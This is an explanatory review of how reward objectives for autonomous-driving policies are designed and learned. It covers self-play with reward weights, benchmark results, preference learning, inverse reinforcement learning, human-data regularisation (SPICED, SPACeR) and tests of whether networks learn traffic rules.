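A harder test is traffic that the policy has never met. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran one trained policy on three benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, three sets of routes | Average driving score | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | Closed-loop score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
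| Waymax | Scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax | Scenes in which the car left the road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The best earlier driver in CARLA was a hand-written program that also received exact positions, while the best in Waymax had learned by imitation. Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used their own formula to calculate the 99.2 out of 100 they also report.

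They examined all 187 Waymax collisions, which occurred in 44,097 scenes. In 104 cases, the simulator's other vehicles caused the crash, for example by swerving into the policy's car. In 78, the scene began with two road users already overlapping, typically the car and a pedestrian. In the remaining five, they judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so that is about one such collision per 20 hours of driving, in recordings that contain a lot of interaction between road users.

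They judged fault themselves, although they published videos of the collisions. Their analysis of nuPlan shows how much this judgement matters. They attribute all 15 collisions there to bad starting positions, sensor noise, pedestrians who didn't react or other drivers running lights. But nuPlan's automatic test for at-fault collisions gave the policy 98.4 out of 100, so it counted at least one collision as the policy's fault.

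Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that the benchmarks have conflicting standards for good driving. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running the light, while braking hard for it can lower the comfort score and stopping lowers progress. A policy with one fixed reward can't suit both. A conditioned policy could use a high red-light weight in CARLA and a low one in nuPlan, but that would only tailor it to each benchmark, without showing which weight is right for real streets.

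### Driving among strangers

If one policy drives every car in training, it may learn habits that work only with copies of itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* with a benchmark called BehaviorBench. They picked 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, with crossing paths, near misses and blocked lanes, and varied what controlled the other vehicles. The table shows results for a policy trained by self-play with a simple fixed reward for arriving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

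| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a network trained on human driving | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 63.7% |

Replayed vehicles don't react, so a higher collision rate among them is partly unavoidable. But when the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car in the same replayed traffic, it caused collisions in only 3.6% of scenes, although it reached the goal in only 12.4% because it can't change lanes. The policy's collision rate among vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model stayed about ten times as high as among copies of itself, with no steady improvement over 100 billion training steps.

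Random weights are meant to prevent this by putting different kinds of driver in the training traffic. The evidence from BehaviorBench is mixed. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a reward-conditioned policy and tested it among vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. At its "normal" setting, it caused collisions in 3.7% of scenes, only slightly below the 4.0% above. The two policies had different controls and reward terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning.

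The amount of training may also matter. Their policies were trained on about 320 years of simulated driving, a thirtieth of Gigaflow's total. They credit Gigaflow with narrowing the gap, but Gigaflow is closed-source and isn't included in the benchmark.

Some developers add human driving data to self-play to make the traffic more familiar. Distelzweig and colleagues instead let the rule-based planner PDM-Closed drive, and their system switches to the fixed-reward policy only when all of the planner's proposals fail. The system also simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second and picks the best. This cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.8% in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, and from 21.2% to 11.5% in replayed traffic.

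### What turning one weight does

A weight is a useful control only if changing it has the intended effect. Distelzweig and colleagues changed one setting of their "normal" driver at a time.

| Change | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Collision weight from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9% | Slightly faster driving |
| Comfort weight from 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations rose from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive | Average speed rose by 0.8 m/s |
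| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | Average speed fell by 2.2 m/s | Comfort violations rose from 0.6 to 4.8 per drive |
| Lane-direction weight cut to about a fiftieth | None | None |

Most settings had roughly the effect their names suggest, but the lane-direction weight had no clear effect, probably because other terms already kept the car aligned with its lane. Cutting the collision weight tenfold changed the collision rate by only a third.

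The effects of combinations are harder to predict. The "cautious" driver gave a much less comfortable ride than the "normal" one, even though its comfort weight was more than twice as high. It had a speed limit of 10 metres per second and lost points whenever it was within eight seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead, so it kept braking and adjusting its speed. In one scene it waited at the entrance to a junction until the simulation ended, while the human driver in the recording had gone straight across.

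Changing the weights also cannot fix a term that measures the wrong thing. Sisask et al. found policies that avoided red lights by driving through the oncoming lane, and a higher red-light weight would only increase the incentive to do so.

### The "careful driver"

With reward conditioning, the designer still has to choose the range of weights to train on and the weights to use on the road. Distelzweig and colleagues list this as a drawback, because designers now have to search for a good range instead of shaping a reward. The range also limits which weights can be used later. Gigaflow's collision weight never exceeds 3, so its policy has not been trained with a weight of 100.

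Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, had to make both choices for a policy that drives from camera images. Reinforcement learning from images would have taken too long, so they first trained a small teacher policy on exact positions, with random reward weights as in Gigaflow. A camera policy then drove all the vehicles in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws traffic as plain coloured boxes, and learned to match the paths the teacher would have taken from the same positions. In a test with a small network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. Finally, they retrained the image-processing part of the network so that it would work with real camera images.

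For use after training, they fixed the weights at a single "careful-driver" setting. It puts the penalties for collisions, leaving the road, red lights and discomfort at the top of their training ranges, but sets the penalty for exceeding the speed limit to zero. The limit here is the human driver's highest speed in the recording plus a margin, which is 5 metres per second in this setting, rather than a posted limit. The simulator separately caps the teacher's speed, so the missing penalty may have had little effect there, but readers still can't infer the weights from a label such as "careful".

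The resulting policy scored 38.5 in the HUGSIM simulator, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human trajectories. DriveZero has since scored higher in HUGSIM. In the second version of NAVSIM, the policy scored 50.1 and the imitation-trained network scored 48.3, but that network reached 54.7 with extra training data on recoveries.

The careful policy did worse in HUGSIM's most difficult scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, scoring 21.6 compared with the imitator's 32.5. It gave way and often got stuck, while the imitator tended to drive fast enough to escape. However, the careful policy's collisions happened at an average speed of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator. Whether the extra 11 points justify the harder impacts again depends on how the objectives are weighted.

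### CounterPlay

A car that hesitates too long might do better if it briefly drove more boldly. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the range of styles in a conditioned policy to find such moments. It starts with a policy trained on 100 billion steps by the BehaviorBench method. On the benchmark's busy scenes, this policy ran out of time in 23% of drives and caused a collision in about 4%.

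When a practice drive fails, CounterPlay goes back to an earlier moment and tries again with five settings, from cautious to aggressive. The critic's predictions of return determine how far back it goes. If the prediction peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the failure, the retry starts from the last saved moment when the prediction was at least 0.5.

A retry counts as a success only if the car arrives without a collision and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless it would have done so just as soon anyway. The system then repeats the retry with fresh random draws to rule out luck. If it succeeds again, training teaches the policy to drive that way under its normal setting. The same few pass-or-fail conditions apply to every style. When Wei and colleagues instead picked the retry with the highest reward under its own weights, the final policy scored 3 points lower.

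The table shows averages over eight kinds of traffic. CounterPlay and the ordinary extra training each used 1 billion further steps.

| Policy | Setting | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Original | Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| Ordinary extra training | Normal | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| CounterPlay | Normal | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| CounterPlay | Halfway to aggressive | 73.6 | 1.79% |
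| CounterPlay | Aggressive | 73.6 | 1.92% |

CounterPlay fixed 46% of the drives that had run out of time, while ordinary extra training fixed 5%. At the normal setting, ordinary extra training reduced collisions slightly more, but CounterPlay got more cars to their goals while keeping most of that reduction in collisions.

The original policy's results also show why a benchmark score alone is a poor guide to the right setting. Switching the policy from normal to aggressive raised its score by 11 points even though collisions rose by a sixth. BehaviorBench gives zero to a car that causes a crash and also to one that merely runs out of time, so a style that turns many timeouts into arrivals can score higher despite a few more crashes.

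Wei and colleagues picked the five settings by hand and note that the search can find only solutions within that set. Using varied settings still helped. The policy scored 65.8 and caused collisions in 3.1% of drives when retries used only the aggressive setting, and it scored 57.0 when they used only the cautious one.

### Letting the passenger choose

Passengers could also choose the setting. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a language model interprets a passenger's spoken request, and the system switches between two policies trained separately with different rewards, one for fast driving and one for comfortable driving, rather than conditioning a single policy on the request. Both policies also respond to "stop".

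At the speed limit, the fast policy receives 3 points per step for its speed and the comfort policy 1.5. The comfort policy also loses the square of its jerk, so a jerk of 2 metres per second cubed subtracts 4 points, more than the policy can gain from speed in that step. Both policies have the same penalties for collisions, speeding, red lights and closing in on the vehicle ahead, so the passenger's choice between them doesn't change the safety penalties. The "stop" reward is an exception because it replaces all the other terms with a penalty for any action that doesn't slow the car, even when a vehicle is close behind.

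The developers tested the system on a simulated road with one lane in each direction, where the policies control only speed. *Drive As You Like* (2025) also covers steering, and its four preset driving styles share most of one network. If a passenger mentions being late, a language model selects the aggressive style, within limits set by the planner's safety constraints.

*Drive My Way* (2026) adjusts the weights for safety, efficiency and comfort according to a passenger's instruction and the traffic situation. Experts review the values before they are used in training, which matters because safety is one of the adjustable weights. A conditioned policy like Gigaflow's receives its collision weight in the same way as its preferred lane position, so a developer who lets passengers adjust the policy must decide which weights they can change.

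## Can the objective be learned from human drivers?

Even a policy with adjustable weights needs someone to write the terms of its reward. Most drivers could not write these terms, but they can drive, and they can usually tell a good drive from a bad one. Researchers use these abilities in three main ways. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recorded drives. Preference learning fits a score to people's choices between drives. Regularised self-play keeps a short written reward and penalises the policy for departing from a model of human driving.

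### Working backwards from recorded drives

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the recorded driving would be a good choice. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), driving suits this approach because recordings are plentiful and a reward is hard to write by hand.

In an early version that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, the reward is a weighted sum of measured features of the drive. The program chooses initial weights, finds a policy that does well under them and compares the policy's return with the human's. If the policy's return is higher, the program changes the weights so that the human's return is higher, then repeats the process. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes their test in a driving simulator, where the learned policies differed in style depending on the style of the demonstrations.

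A single drive is consistent with many objectives. In the parked van example, where each second subtracts 1 point, the slow pass scores best for any collision penalty between 333 and 6,000, so a recording of a slow pass only narrows the penalty to that range.

Drivers also disagree with each other and make mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some earlier methods required the human's drive to have a higher return than every alternative by a fixed margin, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. The maximum-entropy method instead assumes that people choose drives with higher returns more often, with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the drive's return. It then adjusts the reward to make the recorded drives as probable as possible.

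Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues used this method at the driverless-car company Motional in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a scoring network on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Their car generated a varied set of paths, removed unsafe ones with a separate filter and followed the path with the highest learned score. It drove itself in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip and dealt with vehicles cutting in, sudden braking and hotel pick-up zones. Because the filter screened the paths for every decision, the test doesn't show how safe the learned score would be alone.

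### Choosing between two drives

Preference learning needs only a choice between two drives, which is less work than the ratings that Waymo's raters gave to several paths per scene. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), annotators compare two simulated drives and pick the one that acted more ethically. A network gives every step a reward, and R is the sum over the drive. The probability that a person prefers drive A to drive B is then

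P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose the network gives a slow pass of the van 2 points and a fast pass 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that people will choose the slow pass 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. That loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the slow pass and 1.70 if they chose the fast one, so an unexpected choice changes the network much more.

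The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a serious error in the reward can go undetected. If people compare five-second clips of 50 steps each, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises both scores by 5 points and leaves every predicted choice the same. But on a full drive that ends at the destination, the extra reward favors taking longer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two rewards that differ in this way can predict identical preferences but have different best policies.

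Human choices can also reveal faults in a hand-written scoring formula. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li et al., 2025) examined the formula from the second version of NAVSIM, which does not penalise a car for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. Without that allowance, trained human drivers scored 0.87 for lane keeping and 0.97 for traffic lights on the test scenes. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre off-centre for over two seconds, even to make room for a stopped vehicle.

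Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs of paths, each containing the human's path and an alternative. Their annotator preferred the human's path in 92% of the 663 test pairs that set lane keeping against progress, and in 60% of the 503 that differed only in progress. They then trained a model to make the same choices from images and text, and it agreed with the annotator on 76% of the test pairs.

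That result is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the human's path would have agreed with the annotator on 78% of the test pairs. The model wasn't told which path was the human's, however. The annotator, who labelled the whole test set, was one of the researchers. For training, the language model GPT-5 labelled the second kind of pair. For the first kind, the researchers assumed that people would always prefer the human's path, so the model may have learned partly to recognise human paths.

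Some preference labels come from a program instead of people. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores candidate paths with a rule-based program and sorts them by score into three groups, with cut-offs at −0.6 and −1.0. A policy trained on these labels learns the program's standard, including any mistakes in it.

### A pinch of human data

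Cusumano-Towner and colleagues showed with Gigaflow that self-play can produce skilled drivers without human data, but those drivers may develop habits that people don't share. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tests how much human driving data is needed to correct this. The method is called spiced self-play, or SPICED.

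The written reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It does not rule out reversing to the destination or driving on the wrong side of the road. With this reward alone, the policy drove very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other vehicles. When copies of the policy drove together, they collided in only 1% of drives.

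The policy drives fast partly because of discounting. Cornelisse and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second. The policy took 3.8 seconds on average to finish scenes in which the recorded humans took up to nine. At the start of a scene, reaching the goal in 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points, while reaching it in 6.4 seconds, as the spiced policy did, is worth only 0.53.

The method has two stages. First, a network learns by imitation from 200 nine-second recordings, or 30 minutes of driving. All of these come from Waymo's own cars with an expert at the wheel. This network, called the anchor, then stays fixed while a new policy learns by self-play. Training minimises

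L = L_PPO + λ × average of D(h ‖ π)

Here L_PPO is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, h is the anchor and π is the policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's:

D(h ‖ π) = sum over actions a of h(a) × ln(h(a)/π(a))

Suppose the anchor yields at a junction 80% of the time and goes the other 20%. The divergence is 0 for a policy that yields equally often, 0.19 for one that yields half the time and 3.19 for one that yields only 1% of the time. Training calculates the divergence in the situations the policy reaches, including many that no human recorded.

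The weight λ sets how much success the policy gives up to stay close to human habits. At zero, the method is ordinary self-play. At a very high value, the policy would copy the mistakes of the 30-minute anchor, which reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test drives among replayed traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues set λ to 0.075.

Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The table compares the results on 10,000 new scenes with those of SMART, a traffic model that learns by imitation.

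| Method | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | Left the road, replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 9.5% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| SPICED | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| SPICED | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| SPICED | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
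| SPICED | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and sixty times as much data brought no clear further gain. But the 30-minute policy left the road more than twice as often as the policy trained with self-play alone. The combined rate of road departures and collisions, regardless of fault, was 3.3% for self-play alone and 3.4% for the 30-minute policy.

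The remaining at-fault collisions were less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in the car's velocity at impact, which is a good predictor of injury. This change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of collisions with self-play alone and 2.0% with the anchor, and the largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second.

They also measured how closely the policy's driving matched human driving. The average distance ahead of or behind the human driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways distance from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. On Waymo's realism score, which compares speeds, accelerations and distances to other road users with recordings, the policy's score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, despite its higher collision rate. In videos, the spiced policy kept longer gaps, gave way at junctions and didn't cut in.

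The advantage shrinks in difficult traffic. On the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the best spiced policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of drives, about the same as the 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data. On the same scenes, when policies trained on 10,000 maps drove among replayed humans, the 30-minute anchor reduced their at-fault collisions from 4.1% to 2.4%. When they drove among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the rate was 3.2% without the anchor and 3.5% with it. This is consistent with the anchor teaching human conventions rather than better driving in general, but replayed humans are only a rough stand-in for real ones.

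The 30 minutes also exclude the recordings that gave the simulator its roads, starting positions and destinations. These covered up to 50,000 scenes, or about 125 hours. With only ten scenes, the 30-minute version caused collisions in 14% of drives. The method reduces the need for driving demonstrations, but it still needs a wide range of places to practise.

### SPACeR and its larger reference

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already added a human anchor to self-play in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, but their slow simulator ran only 140 million steps in five days. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, later replaced the small anchor with CAT-K, a version of SMART trained on Waymo's full dataset. CAT-K receives the whole scene, while the policy receives only what is near its own car.

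The method, usually written SPACeR, uses the reference model twice. It adds α × ln p(a) to the reward for each action, where p(a) is the probability that CAT-K assigns to that action. It also subtracts β × D(π ‖ p) from the PPO objective. SPICED puts the two policies in D in the opposite order, so its penalty discourages different behavior. The table uses the earlier junction, where people yield 80% of the time.

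| Policy yields | Divergence in SPICED's order | Divergence in SPACeR's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 3.19 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

SPICED's order penalizes a policy more for almost never doing something people often do, while SPACeR's order penalizes a policy less for nearly always picking the most common human action.

On Waymo's realism score, Chang and colleagues' policy reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for CAT-K. It has about a fiftieth as many parameters as CAT-K and simulates traffic nearly ten times as fast as SMART. Speed matters because the researchers want to use the policy as traffic for testing other planners. Most of the improvement came from the divergence. The reward for likely actions had a modest effect and made the policy's behaviour less varied.

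The quality of the reference model made surprisingly little difference. When Chang and colleagues used a model with a tenth of the parameters and a realism score of 0.64, their policy still scored 0.73. Together with SPICED's results, this suggests that a rough model of human driving is enough to keep self-play from producing strange habits. The main SPACeR experiment is weaker evidence for this, because pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings during training and the policy may have learned some human conventions from them.

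Chang and colleagues also found faults in the realism score. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, but their policy drove straight on. The policy stayed on the road but received a low score for its use of the map. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy can score better by repeating the collision.

### Scores from video and language models

Driving recordings contain few crashes, so *RELACS*, by Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, adds counterfactual driving in CARLA. Starting from an expert's drive, it also simulates what happens if the car goes left, right or straight on, or doesn't brake. A network trained on this data scores short videos, with separate outputs for infractions, distance covered and the value of the situation.

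They compared it with two scores from video-prediction models, using driving videos from YouTube. Both scores measure how well the model predicts a drive, so an unusual scene can score poorly even if it isn't dangerous.

| Video | RELACS | Vista | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driving | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Near crash | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Crash | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Only RELACS clearly separates crashes from good driving. It learns from a simulator, so its definition of bad driving comes from CARLA's rules rather than from people. A high rank correlation on existing videos (0.66 here) also doesn't guarantee that the score will stay reliable once a policy is trained to raise it.

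An earlier system described the objective in words. In *LORD*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024) argued that "drive safely" is too vague for a pretrained model to recognise, while a collision is concrete. Their system turns the current scene and the sentence "a collision is happening" into lists of numbers, and the reward is 1 minus the similarity between them. The researchers trained policies in a simple motorway simulator and tested them in denser traffic, where success meant surviving 30 steps.

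| Input to the pretrained model | Avoid a collision | Drive safely |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 65% | 29% |
| Video | 82% | 59% |
| Text | 59% | 24% |

Describing what to avoid worked better each time, although every figure comes from only 17 drives. A hand-written reward for survival and speed reached 59%. Ye and colleagues' policies also drove more slowly than the policy trained on that reward, which makes collisions easier to avoid. Adding a hand-written speed term to the text version brought the speed back. The text version also relied on another hand-made measurement, the time to collision, which a program calculated and put into a sentence.

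Language models can also write the reward as code. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, divide this work among several copies of GPT-4o, which accepts text and images. One sets the aim for each of five training stages, others propose the reward and the traffic to practise in, and another reviews test results and videos. The system tries five combinations at each stage and continues with the best. If the code needs a measurement that the simulator doesn't supply, a human expert decides whether to add it.

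In heavy traffic, the resulting policy overtook successfully in 93 of 100 drives and crashed in the other 7. A policy trained with an expert's reward succeeded in 62%, or 77% when an expert also planned the practice. The system changes both the reward and the practice, so better rewards alone don't explain the gain. A separate method that only rewrites the reward scored 48% with its first version, worse than the expert's reward, and 70% after five revisions.

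Peng and colleagues judge the rewards mainly by how often the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. This measure is still a written objective. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses more human judgement. A language model writes several rewards for a racing game, and the system checks how well each agrees with stored preferences before training. A second model compares videos of the trained policies, and a person comments on the best policy before the next round.

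### Many rewards fit the same driving

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this is often harmless, because a developer needs only a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

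Whether this ambiguity in the reward is harmless depends on where the car will drive. Collision penalties of 1,000 and 5,000 points are both consistent with a driver passing a van slowly. But suppose the car can either turn across traffic immediately, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash, or wait two seconds for a safe gap, with a penalty of 2 points. The expected penalty for turning is 1 point under the first reward and 5 under the second, so a car maximizing the first reward would turn and a car maximizing the second would wait.

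Recordings from more varied situations help narrow the earlier range. If the human waits at this turn, the penalty must be above 2,000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that enough variety of the right kind lets a learned reward work in new environments even if it isn't unique. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) suggests planning for the uncertainty that remains. In the example, a cautious planner would wait, since waiting loses at most 2 points and turning could lose nearly 6.

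People can also label their reasons for preferring a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network learns to predict these labels as well as the preference. A rater who marks "too close", for example, shows that the preference wasn't only about speed.

### When human drivers break the rules

Many people exceed the speed limit and roll through stop signs. The maximum-entropy method can treat an occasional lapse as noise, but not a common habit. If most recorded drivers travel at 55 km/h where the limit is 50, the reward that best explains their driving will favour 55.

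One way to avoid learning bad driving is to choose which drivers to imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues excluded the other vehicles in Waymo's recordings partly because they couldn't be sure how well those people drove. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes another option, learning from demonstrations of varying quality without assuming that every driver is an expert. This can prevent a policy from learning to break rules only if something marks the law-abiding drives as better.

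A written rule can mark driving as an error. Phan-Minh and colleagues put a safety filter before their learned score, and SPICED keeps its penalties for collisions and leaving the road. SPICED's policy drives far better than its anchor, so the written reward can correct some human or copied errors. However, the reward has no term for speed limits, stop signs or red lights, and the policy's inputs don't include them. The results therefore can't show whether half an hour of good driving is enough to teach those rules.

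### Checking a learned reward

Developers can't fully check a learned reward, because they would have to compare it with the correct reward, and if they had that they wouldn't need to learn one. Testing the reward network on choices left out of its training data measures only how well its scores match particular raters' judgments of particular drives. A policy trained on the learned reward may produce drives unlike any of these, for which the scores are very unreliable.

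A developer can still make useful partial checks without knowing the right formula. People can agree that a crash halfway is worse than staying parked, so Knox and colleagues' comparison works for a learned reward as well as a written one. RELACS gives crash videos an average score of 0.54, so the developer would need to find out what score it gives a parked car. Measures that played no part in training are also useful checks. For example, SPICED's anchor was never trained on impact speed, so the drop in severe collisions is better evidence than a higher similarity to the anchor would be.

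Developers can also keep collecting judgements as the policy changes. After each round, the Gran Turismo system adds comparisons of its newly trained policies to its stored preferences, so the next set of rewards has to account for driving that earlier policies never produced. A vision-language model makes most of the comparisons, and its judgement also needs to be checked against people's.

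## Do neural networks learn abstract driving rules?

The rule "stop at a red light" applies at every junction with traffic lights, including junctions that a policy has never encountered. A reward, a ranked list of rules or human data can each produce a policy that stops at red lights in testing, but this behaviour alone doesn't show that the network has learned the rule.

The claim that a policy has learned a rule, such as stopping at a red light, can mean three things. The first is that its behaviour fits the rule, which a tester can check by counting violations in closed-loop drives. The second is that the policy uses the cue in the rule, here the colour of the light. To check this, the tester has to change only the light and keep the rest of the scene the same. The third and most demanding is that the policy applies the rule in scenes that look new. Testing this requires junctions unlike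 those in the training data.

Suppose every traffic light in the training data stood at the right-hand kerb, and another car had usually stopped at it first. Three quite different policies would then pass an ordinary test.

| What the policy responds to | Usual junction, red light, car stopped ahead | Same junction, no car ahead | New junction, light overhead, no car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped car ahead | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
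| A red light at the right-hand kerb | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| A red light anywhere | Stops | Stops | Stops |

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a network can predict braking almost perfectly from that light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. Such a network would not start braking when driving on its own, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

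The experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. One set of imitators trained on the ordinary observations, and another trained on observations that also included the expert's previous action, which appeared as a number on the screen in the Atari games. The extra information made the expert's next action easier to predict, but the imitators that received it performed worse.

Driving data can lead to the same mistake. If a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light, the recording contains 300 steps of a tenth of a second. A network that always repeats its last action is wrong only on the step when the car sets off, but in a closed-loop test it would never leave the junction. The nuPlan network that drove worse when it received the car's past motion is probably an example.

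Reinforcement learning removes this trap, because a car that never sets off gets little reward, but it doesn't remove every misleading cue. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one policy by imitation and another with PPO, then tested both on 10,000 recorded scenes from which they had removed some or all of the other vehicles. Both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals when they were alone, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on.

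Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies rely partly on the mere presence of other traffic, perhaps because nearby cars indicate where the road goes. Empty roads were also rare in the training data. Performance dropped less with more training data. The scenes had no traffic lights, so the experiment doesn't test the red-light example.

### The Tartu study

A University of Tartu study published in August 2026 (Sisask et al.) tested a self-play policy on one traffic rule at a time. The researchers want to put the policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes.

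Each practice drive lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a square 200 metres on each side. Copies of the policy control 32 vehicles, ranging from bicycles to buses. Pedestrians cross the road along fixed paths, some away from crosswalks. The traffic lights are off in half the drives, and in the rest they change at random after 0.5 to 10 seconds.

The policy receives the position, size and speed of the 63 nearest objects, but not their type, because the perception system on the real car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. It also receives the 200 nearest pieces of the map, which marks traffic lights, stop lines and crosswalks as special lines. Training used PPO and took 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The policy used in the rule tests gained 57 years of driving experience in that time.

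As in Gigaflow, most of the reward weights vary at random from one vehicle to the next.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint, to within 1 to 3 metres | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the road edge | −weight × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with a weight from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | −weight, from 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −weight per step, from 0 to 0.01 |
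| Position and heading in the lane | Small rewards and penalties per step |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step |

The reward has no penalty for crossing a stop line that has no traffic light, and no term for how the car treats pedestrians. For the tests, Sisask et al. set all the weights to their maximum. They built the scenarios on the Tartu map and judged the results by eye.

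**Turning from the correct lane.** In 128 scenarios, the car started in the wrong lane for a turn it had to make. It turned from the wrong lane only once. It usually changed lanes almost immediately for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn.

The behaviour clearly fits the rule, although no reward term mentions turning lanes. The policy may have learned the behaviour indirectly from the waypoints, which lie on routes through a graph that connects two lanes only if a driver may legally go from one to the other. A car that followed its waypoints in training would therefore often have been in the correct lane already. The policy was also tested in the city where it was trained, so the tests don't show how it would behave on unfamiliar streets.

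**Giving way at stop lines.** In 63 scenarios, two copies of the policy met at a junction or roundabout. One was on the main road, and the other approached a stop line from a side road. They would have collided if both had kept their speed. No vehicles collided, which is good but not conclusive, because a policy that crashed in 5% of such encounters would still get through all 63 without a crash about one time in 25.

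The vehicles avoided each other without following the rule. In 59% of the scenarios, the car on the main road yielded to the car on the side road. Sisask et al. repeated all 63 scenarios with the stop lines hidden from the policy, and which car yielded changed in only one, where the car on the side road yielded only when its stop line was hidden. The test therefore provides no evidence that the policy uses the stop lines.

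This is unsurprising given the reward, which did not penalize crossing a stop line. The policy also trained only with copies of itself, and copies can avoid each other using any convention they share, such as having the car further from the junction wait. Human drivers on a main road expect cars on the side road to wait, but self-play alone gave the policy no reason to learn that.

A simple penalty for crossing the line would not have taught the right rule either, because the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Yield signs are far more common in Tartu, and a driver at one may cross the line if nobody is coming. The right penalty would apply when a car fails to yield, but Sisask et al. have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

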